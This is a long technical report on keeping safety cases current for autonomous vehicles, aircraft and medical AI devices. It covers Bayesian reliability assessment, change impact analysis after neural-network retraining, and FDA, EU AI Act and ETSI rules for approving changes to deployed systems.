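Analysts therefore need to count how often the aircraft needed the safeguard, and record this separately from whether the safeguard worked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, take similar care with a self-driving car's safety monitor. They count each decision by the monitor, rather than each camera or radar sample, as one demand. They also explain why it can be hard to judge whether a decision was right.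 If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

Separating the two causes in the taxiing example also shows that most of the increase in risk comes from the environment, although Denney and Pai present the ratio of 1.49 as the effect of relaxing the barrier. The lower failover estimate alone raises the risk from hidden markings by about 14%, and the higher estimate for the markings alone raises it by a third.

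The indicator's threshold is too tight for such a small sample. Even with ten real demands, a barrier exactly as good as in the flight tests would breach the limit of 2 failures in 10 about 47% of the time. The rule that a breach makes the claim false is therefore too strict for samples this small, where a breach is only a reason to investigate.

The target also has a problem. Denney and Pai allow one overrun per million taxi operations across all conditions. The wet, dusky conditions in their example account for 10% of operations, so they allow one overrun per 100,000 operations there. That uses the whole allowance and leaves none for the other 900,000 operations in each million. The baseline of 1.60 per 100,000 exceeds even this limit, although the example assumes that the baseline meets the target. The numbers are only illustrations, but a real safety case would need to reconcile them.

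The prototype in AdvoCATE also passes only the means through the risk model. The failover estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.714, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the fall is well within the uncertainty. A duty holder who sees "2.39 in 100,000" cannot know this. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through to the final result.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

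Herd and Heinemann monitor their traffic-cone detector using subjective logic, which represents uncertainty explicitly. The monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. It counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance, and as a success otherwise.

Suppose three frames in a window of ten are violations. The usual formulas give the window a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The software then updates the claim in two steps. The first step adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence, which reduces uncertainty. This alone would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because the window has ten frames and the test data contain roughly 2,400 cones. The second step therefore moves some of the claim's belief directly to disbelief, and moves more if the window contained more violations.

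In one simulated scene, belief dropped when the network missed several cones, probably because other cones blocked its view, and then recovered slowly. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced little data. The method behaved as intended, but these tests took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A car on a real road would need another way to detect what it had missed.

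The counting problem is worse here. The monitor scores a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on an empty road would raise belief that the network detects cones. It also scores a frame as a success when the network misses four cones out of ten. Belief would therefore keep rising even if the network missed 40% of the cones in every frame, although it missed only about 4% in the tests that support the claim. Counting only frames that contain cones would fix the first fault, and a stricter threshold would reduce the second.

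Herd and Heinemann also assume that the windows are independent. Consecutive windows on the same stretch of road show much the same scene, so a long drive provides less evidence than the same number of independent frames would. They plan to model this dependence later. Meanwhile, they suggest that operators respond only to drops in confidence that last for a minimum period, and that software increase a claim's uncertainty when its evidence gets old.

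### Rare events and conservative Bayesian inference

Overruns are so rare that operating data may never contain enough of them to check the target directly. A Bayesian calculation supplements the data with a prior, a distribution that describes what people believed beforehand. But a full prior such as Beta(24, 8) specifies how likely every possible value is, which is more than anyone knows. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on these extra assumptions.

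Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a weaker statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our engineering goal". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after taking the data into account, and reports that confidence.

Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, ε the goal and p the limit that they want to claim. After n miles without a failure, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is within p is:

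θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit. Such systems are the hardest to tell apart because even the bad one rarely fails.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, who they estimate have 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Standard statistics require 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident. The 69 million figure therefore depends on the prior 90% confidence, which someone has to justify from the design and earlier tests.

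Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the taxiing aircraft's overruns are ten times rarer than the target of one per million. The formula then requires about 830,000 operations without an overrun, and the aircraft would have to stay the same throughout. Denney and Pai have not yet tried the method. They think the risk ratio partly avoids the problem, because it measures how much the risk has changed and relies less on the exact probability.

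The word "conservative" can give false reassurance. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that a prior is conservative relative to a particular claim. The most pessimistic prior for "the failure rate is within this limit" may not be the most pessimistic one for "the next million operations will be free of failures", so an assessor who reuses it may be too optimistic.

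Poor records can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that makes one error after 900 billion correct decisions, and ask how many further correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence. If the log records only that an error occurred, roughly ten billion are enough. If it also records whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger, about ten trillion are needed, and under weaker prior assumptions no number is enough. One missed danger is strong evidence against the monitor if a good monitor would almost never miss one, but the assessor can't see this evidence when the log omits the type of error.

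### Data from the wrong conditions

Hidden runway markings in four of ten operations should have seemed odd, because that would happen about once in a thousand such samples if the true rate were 5%. The Bayesian update raised the estimate only to 6.7%, because the earlier records carry the weight of 200 operations. Perhaps the paint had worn off, or perhaps all ten operations took place during one bad week. The formula gives the same answer either way, so someone has to inspect the runway to find the cause.

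A single overall failure rate can also hide a dangerous situation. If a detector misses 1% of objects normally and 20% on rainy nights, and rainy nights make up 2% of its driving, its overall rate is about 1.4%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain, high wind and darkness, and weights each record by how often its conditions occur. If it is unclear which conditions apply, the software divides an observation between the possible combinations. In a test on an object detector, this method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that one overall rate hid. However, each record contains less evidence, and three yes-or-no conditions already produce eight records.

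Long periods without failure can mislead in a similar way. Most of these calculations assume that each operation is independent of the last, but a dry summer produces a long run of easy operations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long run without failures suggests that the tests may all have been easy.

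Evidence from other conditions still has some value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a self-driving car with a winter record that is now driving in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones in their example. This requires good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old, which an operator who suspects practical drift doesn't have.

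### Causes that nobody is counting

The risk ratio, like any monitor, can miss a hazard that nobody has listed. If condensation inside the camera housing began to distort the images, the ratio could stay at 1 while the aircraft became more dangerous. Conservative Bayesian inference wouldn't help if the assessor applied it only to the listed barriers. If the assessor applied it to the number of overruns instead, it would cover every cause, including the condensation, but the first warning might be an overrun.

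## Why is it hard to keep a safety case current?

A safety case rests partly on predictions made before operation begins, so it usually needs revising even if nobody changes the system. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on published literature and discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers. They found that safety standards required revision but gave little guidance on how to do it.

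The main difficulty is the ripple effect, in which one change to a safety case makes others necessary. Suppose an airline fits a new camera to its taxiing aircraft. The flight tests of perception failover used the old camera, so the claim they support is now in doubt, as is the top-level claim that the aircraft will stay on the runway. If engineers respond by changing when the network disengages, they may also change how far off the line the aircraft is when emergency braking starts, which would put the braking tests in doubt too.

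Following these effects by hand is slow in a large safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Four hundred documents form nearly 80,000 pairs, and somebody has to know which of them are related, though most are not. Engineers may also have to reconstruct unwritten assumptions before they can judge a change.

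### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid divide maintenance into a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. There are five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or context that it challenges, and mark that element with a cross.
3. Trace the effects through the argument.
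4. Choose a repair, such as weakening a claim, restricting where the system may operate, finding new evidence or changing the design.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

A repair can cause damage elsewhere, so engineers may go round the steps several times.

It is hard to notice when a safety case has gone out of date, because people's behaviour can change while the equipment stays the same. Some British trains sound a buzzer when they pass a signal at danger. A driver who hears the buzzer too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety case assumed that drivers would react, but the train has not changed and nobody has filed a change request.

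In the third step, doubt about evidence spreads upwards, as the colours do in AdvoCATE. Doubt about context also spreads downwards, because everything below a claim inherits its context. In the taxiing argument, the new camera changes C1, the approved version of the aircraft, which is attached to the top claim, so all four sub-claims and their evidence become suspect. An engineer can probably clear the braking tests, unless the camera also triggers the brakes. The records of runway surface and weather are still accurate, but they may no longer support G3, because the new camera may miss markings that the old one could detect. The engineer therefore has to check both whether each document is still correct and whether it still supports its claim.

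This tracing is deliberately pessimistic. It finds everything the change could affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record why they judged an element unaffected, since a wrong judgement can hide the rest of the damage. They built the rules into a tool called the Safety Argument Manager and found such a tool vital for all but trivial examples. But they maintain that no tool can assess the impact mechanically.

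Their worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. One branch of the argument relies on an analysis of the software, which gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and another relies on tests. After approval, engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the five-second claim, so the operator could accept a weaker argument for a while. The better repair is to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, the engineers restate one claim, update the reference to the results, and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

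The damage stays small because the argument has a safety margin and two independent kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend designing both into safety arguments, and compare the margin to a car's crumple zone. The margin and the extra evidence cost money before anyone knows whether they will be needed, so a company rushing for approval has a reason to leave them out.

The diagram also omits some dependencies. One analysis may use failure rates from another, but Goal Structuring Notation does not record that link, so anyone who starts from the diagram can miss it.

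### Finding what a change affects

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and evidence a change affects. Engineers who miss an affected claim leave a false statement in the safety case. They can also flag too many claims, in which case they spend days checking ones the change didn't affect and may start to skim.

The basic technique is traceability, which means recording which requirement led to which design, code, test and claim. Engineers can then follow the links from whatever changed. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) describes SAFA, a tool that uses these links to collect everything connected to a requirement into an "artifact tree". SAFA then compares the tree with the one for the last approved version and displays the differences as a "delta tree".

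*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) describes a drone that must fetch data on restricted airspace when flying autonomously. The drone originally met part of this requirement by checking for airspace information continuously, but engineers later replaced that design. The paper's tool, SAFA, shows the change in a "delta tree", with the old design and its code in red and the new ones in green. An engineer still has to decide whether the replacement is good enough. In a user study, SAFA helped people identify changes that might affect safety.

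Machines can check some evidence. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes turning every piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, and labelling the parts of the argument. After a change, a query highlights the evidence that no longer holds. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle. The method suits a test score better than an expert's opinion that the list of hazards is complete.

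Safety contracts limit how much of the safety case a change affects. Like the trucks' conditional certificates, a contract pairs a component's guarantees with the assumptions behind them. If the new camera still meets the old camera's contract, engineers don't need to revisit claims that rely only on that contract. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) also adds thresholds to contracts so that engineers can check them against operating data. An incomplete contract can miss a harmful change, however. If it specifies the camera's resolution but not its behaviour in glare, a new camera could meet the contract and still perform worse in glare.

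Modular safety cases apply the same idea to whole sections of the argument. An avionics industry group proposed them so that companies could handle change as a series of small steps instead of occasional big updates. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, tried the group's process on a real industrial system. They found that it lacked detailed guidance on handling the impact of a change, and added steps for doing so.

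Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's *Safety Case Maintenance* reviews 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020, which describe 26 approaches. Seventeen can flag elements that a change has not affected. Only eight automatically trace how a change to one element affects others, and only two quantify the impact. The review lists none as specifically covering a change in the operating environment, so they would be little help to an airport whose runway paint is fading.

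### What engineers do

De la Vara, Borg and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners in 28 countries about how they check safety evidence after a change (*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, 2016). Many do it by reading documents and asking colleagues. Of those who answered for each item, 56% had no automated help when a safety case changed and 68% had none when assumptions or operating conditions changed, compared with 32% for source code. Respondents named 98 different tools, and Excel and Word were among the common ones.

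The figure for assumptions is the most worrying. De la Vara and colleagues link badly managed changes in assumptions to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and to more recent accidents.

Half of the respondents said they had lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects, and a third said they had struggled that often to work out how a change affected safety. But respondents with more automation or more experience did not report clearly fewer problems. These correlations are weak, and the respondents were volunteers whom the researchers recruited partly through online groups, so the results can't show that tools are useless. They suggest that the tools of the time left much of the difficulty in place.

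The survey also found that 29% of respondents had seen changes affect a safety case in few projects or none. This is surprising, because a safety case refers to so many other parts of a project. The changes may have come before anyone wrote the safety case, or they may not have mattered. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that many companies were not managing the evolution of their safety cases adequately, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

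### Why retraining is worse

All these techniques work best when engineers can identify what changed. If a programmer edits ten lines of ordinary code, software can list the functions that use them, and many tests of the rest of the program remain valid. Retraining a neural network can adjust millions of parameters at once, so engineers can't separate the affected parts from the rest in the same way. A delta tree would show that one network had replaced another, but not whether the new one is worse at handling shadows.

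Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a network. Current practice therefore requires a full reassessment and a new safety case after retraining. The TaxiNet retraining experiments support this caution.

A full reassessment can require a lot of testing. Suppose engineers must show, for the safety case, that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so engineers need that many independent, failure-free trials for 95% confidence. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the network would have only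 a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

These trials are evidence about only one version. If engineers can't show that the old results still apply, the next version needs another 30,000 trials, and twenty versions need 600,000. A simulator can run that many, but then the safety case also needs evidence that the simulator resembles the real runway.

Picardi and colleagues want the work to be in proportion to the change. They draw on transfer learning, in which engineers keep most of a network's layers fixed and retrain the rest. In "transfer assurance", parts of the safety case would stay fixed while engineers reassess the others. Keeping a part fixed is reasonable if it doesn't depend on the network's parameters, such as the reasons for choosing a 2-metre limit. It is harder to justify for test results, because retraining even the last few layers can change any of the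 network's outputs. Picardi and colleagues present transfer assurance as a concept with open problems and expect people to assess the impact of each change. Sometimes the best response is to leave the network unchanged and restrict where the system operates.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

One shortcut is to compare the new version with the old one. If the old version was safe enough and the new one is no riskier, the new one is safe enough too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) turns this argument into a reusable "continuous-evolution pattern". The pattern's top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. It supports this claim with a controlled process for making and reversing updates, a comparison with the previous version, safety performance indicators that stay within preset limits,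 and a record of who approved the revised safety case.

The comparison is the weakest part. The pattern requires that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant degradation, but a small test can easily miss real degradation. Suppose the old version fails three times in 30,000 trials and the new version fails six times in the same number. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it would not count as significant at the usual 5% level. The fewer trials a company runs, the easier it is for an update to pass.

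Another, stricter pattern from Lee and colleagues requires statistical confidence that any extra risk stays within a set margin, so too little testing makes the update less likely to pass. When failures are rare, this takes many trials. If both versions fail about once in 10,000 trials, engineers need roughly 260,000 trials of each to rule out a doubling of the rate with 95% confidence, even if they accept a one-in-five chance of rejecting an equally good version. To rule out an increase of more than 2%, they need over 300 million trials of each. On these figures, comparing the versions takes more testing than starting again. Comparison saves effort only when engineers measure more frequent events, such as late disengagements, or run both versions on the same cases and find that they mostly fail on the same ones.

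Lee and colleagues applied the stricter pattern to a pilot system that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Across 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% between the model and a person, and 3.0% between two people. They then checked the 2.8% against a 5% limit on the rate itself, not on any increase over the rate for two people. A rate of 4.9%, almost two-thirds higher than for two people, would therefore also have passed this check.

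Small allowed increases in risk also add up. If each update may be 2% riskier than the version before it, twenty updates can raise the risk by 49% (1.02²⁰ = 1.49) and thirty-five can double it, even if every comparison is correct. A company can prevent this by comparing each update with the version that people originally approved, so that 2% is the limit for the whole series. It then has to keep that version working and run it on any new tests.

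A comparison of networks can also miss effects on the rest of the system. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied a self-driving vehicle with a learned controller and a separate monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective. Suppose the old controller makes 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor catches 90 and misses 10. The new controller makes only 50, but they are harder to recognise, so the monitor catches 30 and misses 20. The safety case therefore needs a comparison of whole vehicles.

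Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases of this kind will be hard to run for large AI systems. Operating data may arrive faster than anyone can assess it. Automatically restructuring an argument when the system's behaviour changes is computationally complex, and goes well beyond the update rules that change a value or a colour. The field also lacks common standards and reliable software for managing changing evidence. Companies that build on another firm's model face the added risk that the firm will change it without telling them.

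### Safety factories

Software companies already release frequent changes to very large programs. They keep everything in one shared store, and each change sets off an automatic "build" that assembles and tests the program. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) propose in *Safety Factories* to treat safety cases the same way.

Engineers would write hazard logs, requirements and safety arguments in machine-readable form and store them beside the code, with each piece of information in only one place. When someone changed the system, software would trace the effects through the safety case and rerun the relevant checks and tests. This "safety build" would succeed only if every claim had enough evidence. During development, engineers could put known gaps on a visible list and tolerate them for a time. Assessors would query the live safety case instead of reading PDFs, and the store would record who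 wrote, changed and checked each line.

There is a good case for automating this work, because software can check every recorded link after every change. A team with a spreadsheet can't do that, and people's attention lapses over hundreds of pages. Software could alert an engineer within minutes that a braking test covered an earlier brake design. Speed also matters for safety, because a company that takes six months to revise its safety case must either delay fixing a dangerous fault or release the fix with an out-of-date argument. If software finds the outdated references, engineers have more time to think about hazards.

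There is little evidence for the proposal. *Safety Factories* is a short manifesto that reports no trial, and Wagner's company, Edge Case, is developing a commercial product on the same principles. A successful build would show that the safety case is consistent and that its evidence passes the specified checks, but not that those are the right checks. Like any monitor, it would also miss an unlisted hazard. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner acknowledge part of this problem. They note that choosing the checks is not trivial, and that engineers must record dependencies in enough detail to catch every affected item without causing too many false alarms.

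Safety builds suit retrained networks less well than ordinary code. A software factory is efficient because the work depends on the size of the change, not the size of the system. Nobody can reliably measure how much a network's behaviour has changed without testing it, so a safety build might have to rerun every test that involves the network, though it could do this overnight and without skipping any. Many companies now rely instead on an engineer who reads documents and asks colleagues, and who can also miss things.

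## What must happen when an approved system changes?

Once engineers know what a change affects, someone has to decide whether the changed system may go into use. Regulators have three main options, which most laws combine: approve the system again, approve a range of changes in advance, or assess the system continuously while it operates.

| | Approve again | Approve in advance | Assess continuously |
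|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the change | The manufacturer decides whether it is significant. If so, a regulator or other assessor judges the changed product | The regulator judges a plan, and the manufacturer judges each change against it | Software checks the measurements, and the manufacturer or an auditor judges the results |
| Evidence | New tests of the changed product | Tests named in the plan, with pass marks set beforehand | Operating data and repeated tests |
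| Outside the limits | The change waits for approval | The manufacturer drops the change or applies again | The manufacturer investigates, corrects, restricts or withdraws the product |

Medical regulators have the most detailed rules on planned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates its rules with imaginary products. This comparison uses one of them throughout, intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

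### Approving the system again

In the US, the manufacturer of most such devices needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is significant. If it decides that the change isn't, it documents and releases it, so the FDA may never examine a change whose effects the manufacturer has underestimated.

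Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. This assessment, first done before sale, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change made after sale is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a different company makes such a modification and the system remains high-risk, that company takes on the original provider's duties.

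The Act lets providers carry out the new assessment themselves for many high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Medical software that counts as high-risk, however, needs an independent assessor.

Reapproval suits changes that somebody makes deliberately. If the manufacturer retrains the hospital alarm, the result is a new version that can be tested. But if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has modified the software. Neither the US nor the EU rule on modifications requires a new approval in that case.

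The other drawback is delay. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), warns that traditional approval can hold up important updates. When an update fixes a fault, patients depend on the faulty version until the update is approved.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists changes that a manufacturer intends to make and explains how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into US law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

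- The Description of Modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

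The plan for the hospital alarm allows retraining to reduce false alarms. A new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. In the FDA's example of an allowed change, the retrained model passes both tests. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version.

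In the example of a disallowed change, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses. Early warning would be valuable, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

Even a listed change can fall outside the plan. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs to submit a new application. This requirement is strict but sensible, because a manufacturer that could replace the reference standard after seeing the data could choose one that made its product look better.

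A device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. A manufacturer does nothing wrong by deciding not to make a planned change.

The FDA's example compares each new version with the original device, so small permitted losses can't add up over many updates. If the original detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is two percentage points, every later version must show a sensitivity above 88%.

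Showing this takes a lot of data. If both the old and new versions have a true detection rate of 90%, the manufacturer needs about 2,800 episodes per version for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

A manufacturer that can keep trying is also more likely to pass a test by luck. Suppose a version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The regulators' forum expects a plan to explain how the manufacturer will record failed tests and keep failed changes out of use. Those records matter because a pass on the twentieth attempt is much weaker evidence than one on the first.

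The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, including through continuous learning. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on these updates and discuss them with the agency early.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change in such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The main difference from the US is that the FDA explicitly authorises the plan, whereas an EU provider that assesses its own system also judges its own plan.

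These plans resemble the conditional certificates for trucks described earlier, because experts settle the permitted outcomes beforehand. They also share the certificates' weakness, because the experts have to foresee what could go wrong. A later application should summarise the changes made under a plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to recheck whether they were adequate, so the quality of the original plan matters for years.

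The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, is advisory, though the law behind it is binding. Guidance on plans for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), although FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a priority. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the year from October 2026 include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives and draft guidance on generative AI.

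Other countries are at different stages. Medmarc notes that Australia has published draft guidance. Under the international principles, planned changes should stay within the device's original intended use, but the principles are voluntary. IMDRF acknowledges that some countries may not accept plans for such changes.

### Monitoring after sale

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the product, so monitoring is also needed to detect when the patients it is used on become sicker. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect falling performance, including in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version.

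The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's life, following a written plan, to check that it still complies. If it doesn't, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices have their own incident rules, which cover most of this reporting.

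These duties take effect in stages. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so older guides may give the wrong dates.

Generative AI makes monitoring more important because a product's behaviour may change without a distinct update. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring might include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback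 on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device maker may also need to monitor the general-purpose model its product is built on.

This trade would give patients earlier access to useful devices but expose them to risks the manufacturer might have found in testing. The trade is worth making only if the monitoring works and somebody has the power to act on what it finds. Lenz notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept this kind of trade. The paper is a request for comments and changes no rules.

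Britain is moving in a similar direction. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. They include continuous monitoring in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The commission also proposed authorising products in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to learner drivers' L-plates.

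The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had also looked at planned changes. In March, Britain's medicines and devices regulator gave it a presentation on change control plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026).

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations before a separate cross-government response. Staged authorisation and any new monitoring duties would bind manufacturers only if the government put them into legislation. Until then, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still apply.

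The commission also recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, welcomed this in Healthcare Management and agreed that clinicians should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. For example, a nurse who relies on an alarm can't tell that an update the night before made it less sensitive.

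### The ETSI cycle

Continuous assessment goes further than monitoring if the product's compliance status depends on the latest data. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for this, TS 104 008, which it announced on 29 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). The method, Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment, translates general legal requirements into measurable criteria, then relies on continuous evidence collection and automated reporting.

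For the hospital alarm, the cycle might work like this:

1. A trigger starts an assessment. It could be a new model version, a date in the calendar or a shift in the patients' signals.
2. Software gathers evidence, such as test results, operating logs and the version number installed at each hospital.
3. It compares the measurements with thresholds that people have derived from the requirements.
4. It updates the product's status, for example from "compliant" to "under review".
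5. Outside reviewers examine the criteria, the evidence and the way the software reached its result.

After a system's status changes, somebody still has to compare the alternatives and decide what to do next. Switching off a hospital alarm, for example, could be more dangerous than leaving a slightly worse one running. Returning to the previous version might be best, unless that version has the fault that the update was meant to fix.

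ETSI presents the specification as support for compliance with the EU AI Act, but it is voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a system complies. Under the Act, that presumption comes mainly from following harmonised standards that the EU has formally recognised.

### What can a machine-readable metric establish?

Software is very well suited to checking some facts, such as whether every hospital runs the approved version, whether a required test took place on that version, and whether the result was above the threshold. People often get such facts wrong when they compare documents by hand.

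Performance is harder to measure because, as with the rovers' position errors, the alarm's log doesn't include the episodes it missed. Someone may have to review patients' records to find them, and the results could arrive weeks later. If the number of alarms falls, the manufacturer can't tell from the count alone whether patients are healthier or the software is missing more episodes.

An average can also hide a serious loss, as with the object detector on rainy nights. Suppose the original alarm detects 90% of 1,000 unstable episodes, 900 in adults and 100 in children. A new version detects 92% of the adults' episodes and 70% of the children's, which is 89.8% overall.

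| | Adults (900 episodes) | Children (100 episodes) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 810 detected (90%) | 90 detected (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| New version | 828 detected (92%) | 70 detected (70%) | 898 (89.8%) |

The overall figure has barely changed and is well above the 88% limit, but the alarm now misses three times as many episodes in children. Separate thresholds for each group would catch this if somebody thought to set them and the data included enough children.

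Even a correct measurement needs an argument to connect it to safety. A sensitivity of 90% supports a claim that patients are safe only if 90% is enough, nurses respond to the alarm in time, and the missed episodes aren't the most dangerous ones. Engineers could measure some of these things, but deciding that 90% is enough means deciding how much harm is acceptable. A "compliant" status can't establish that 90% is enough, although it may appear to.

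### Automated vehicles

The most explicit new requirement for a safety case is in the international rules for fully driverless systems that the United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk, and they need a safety management system, credible tests, and continuous monitoring and reporting in service.

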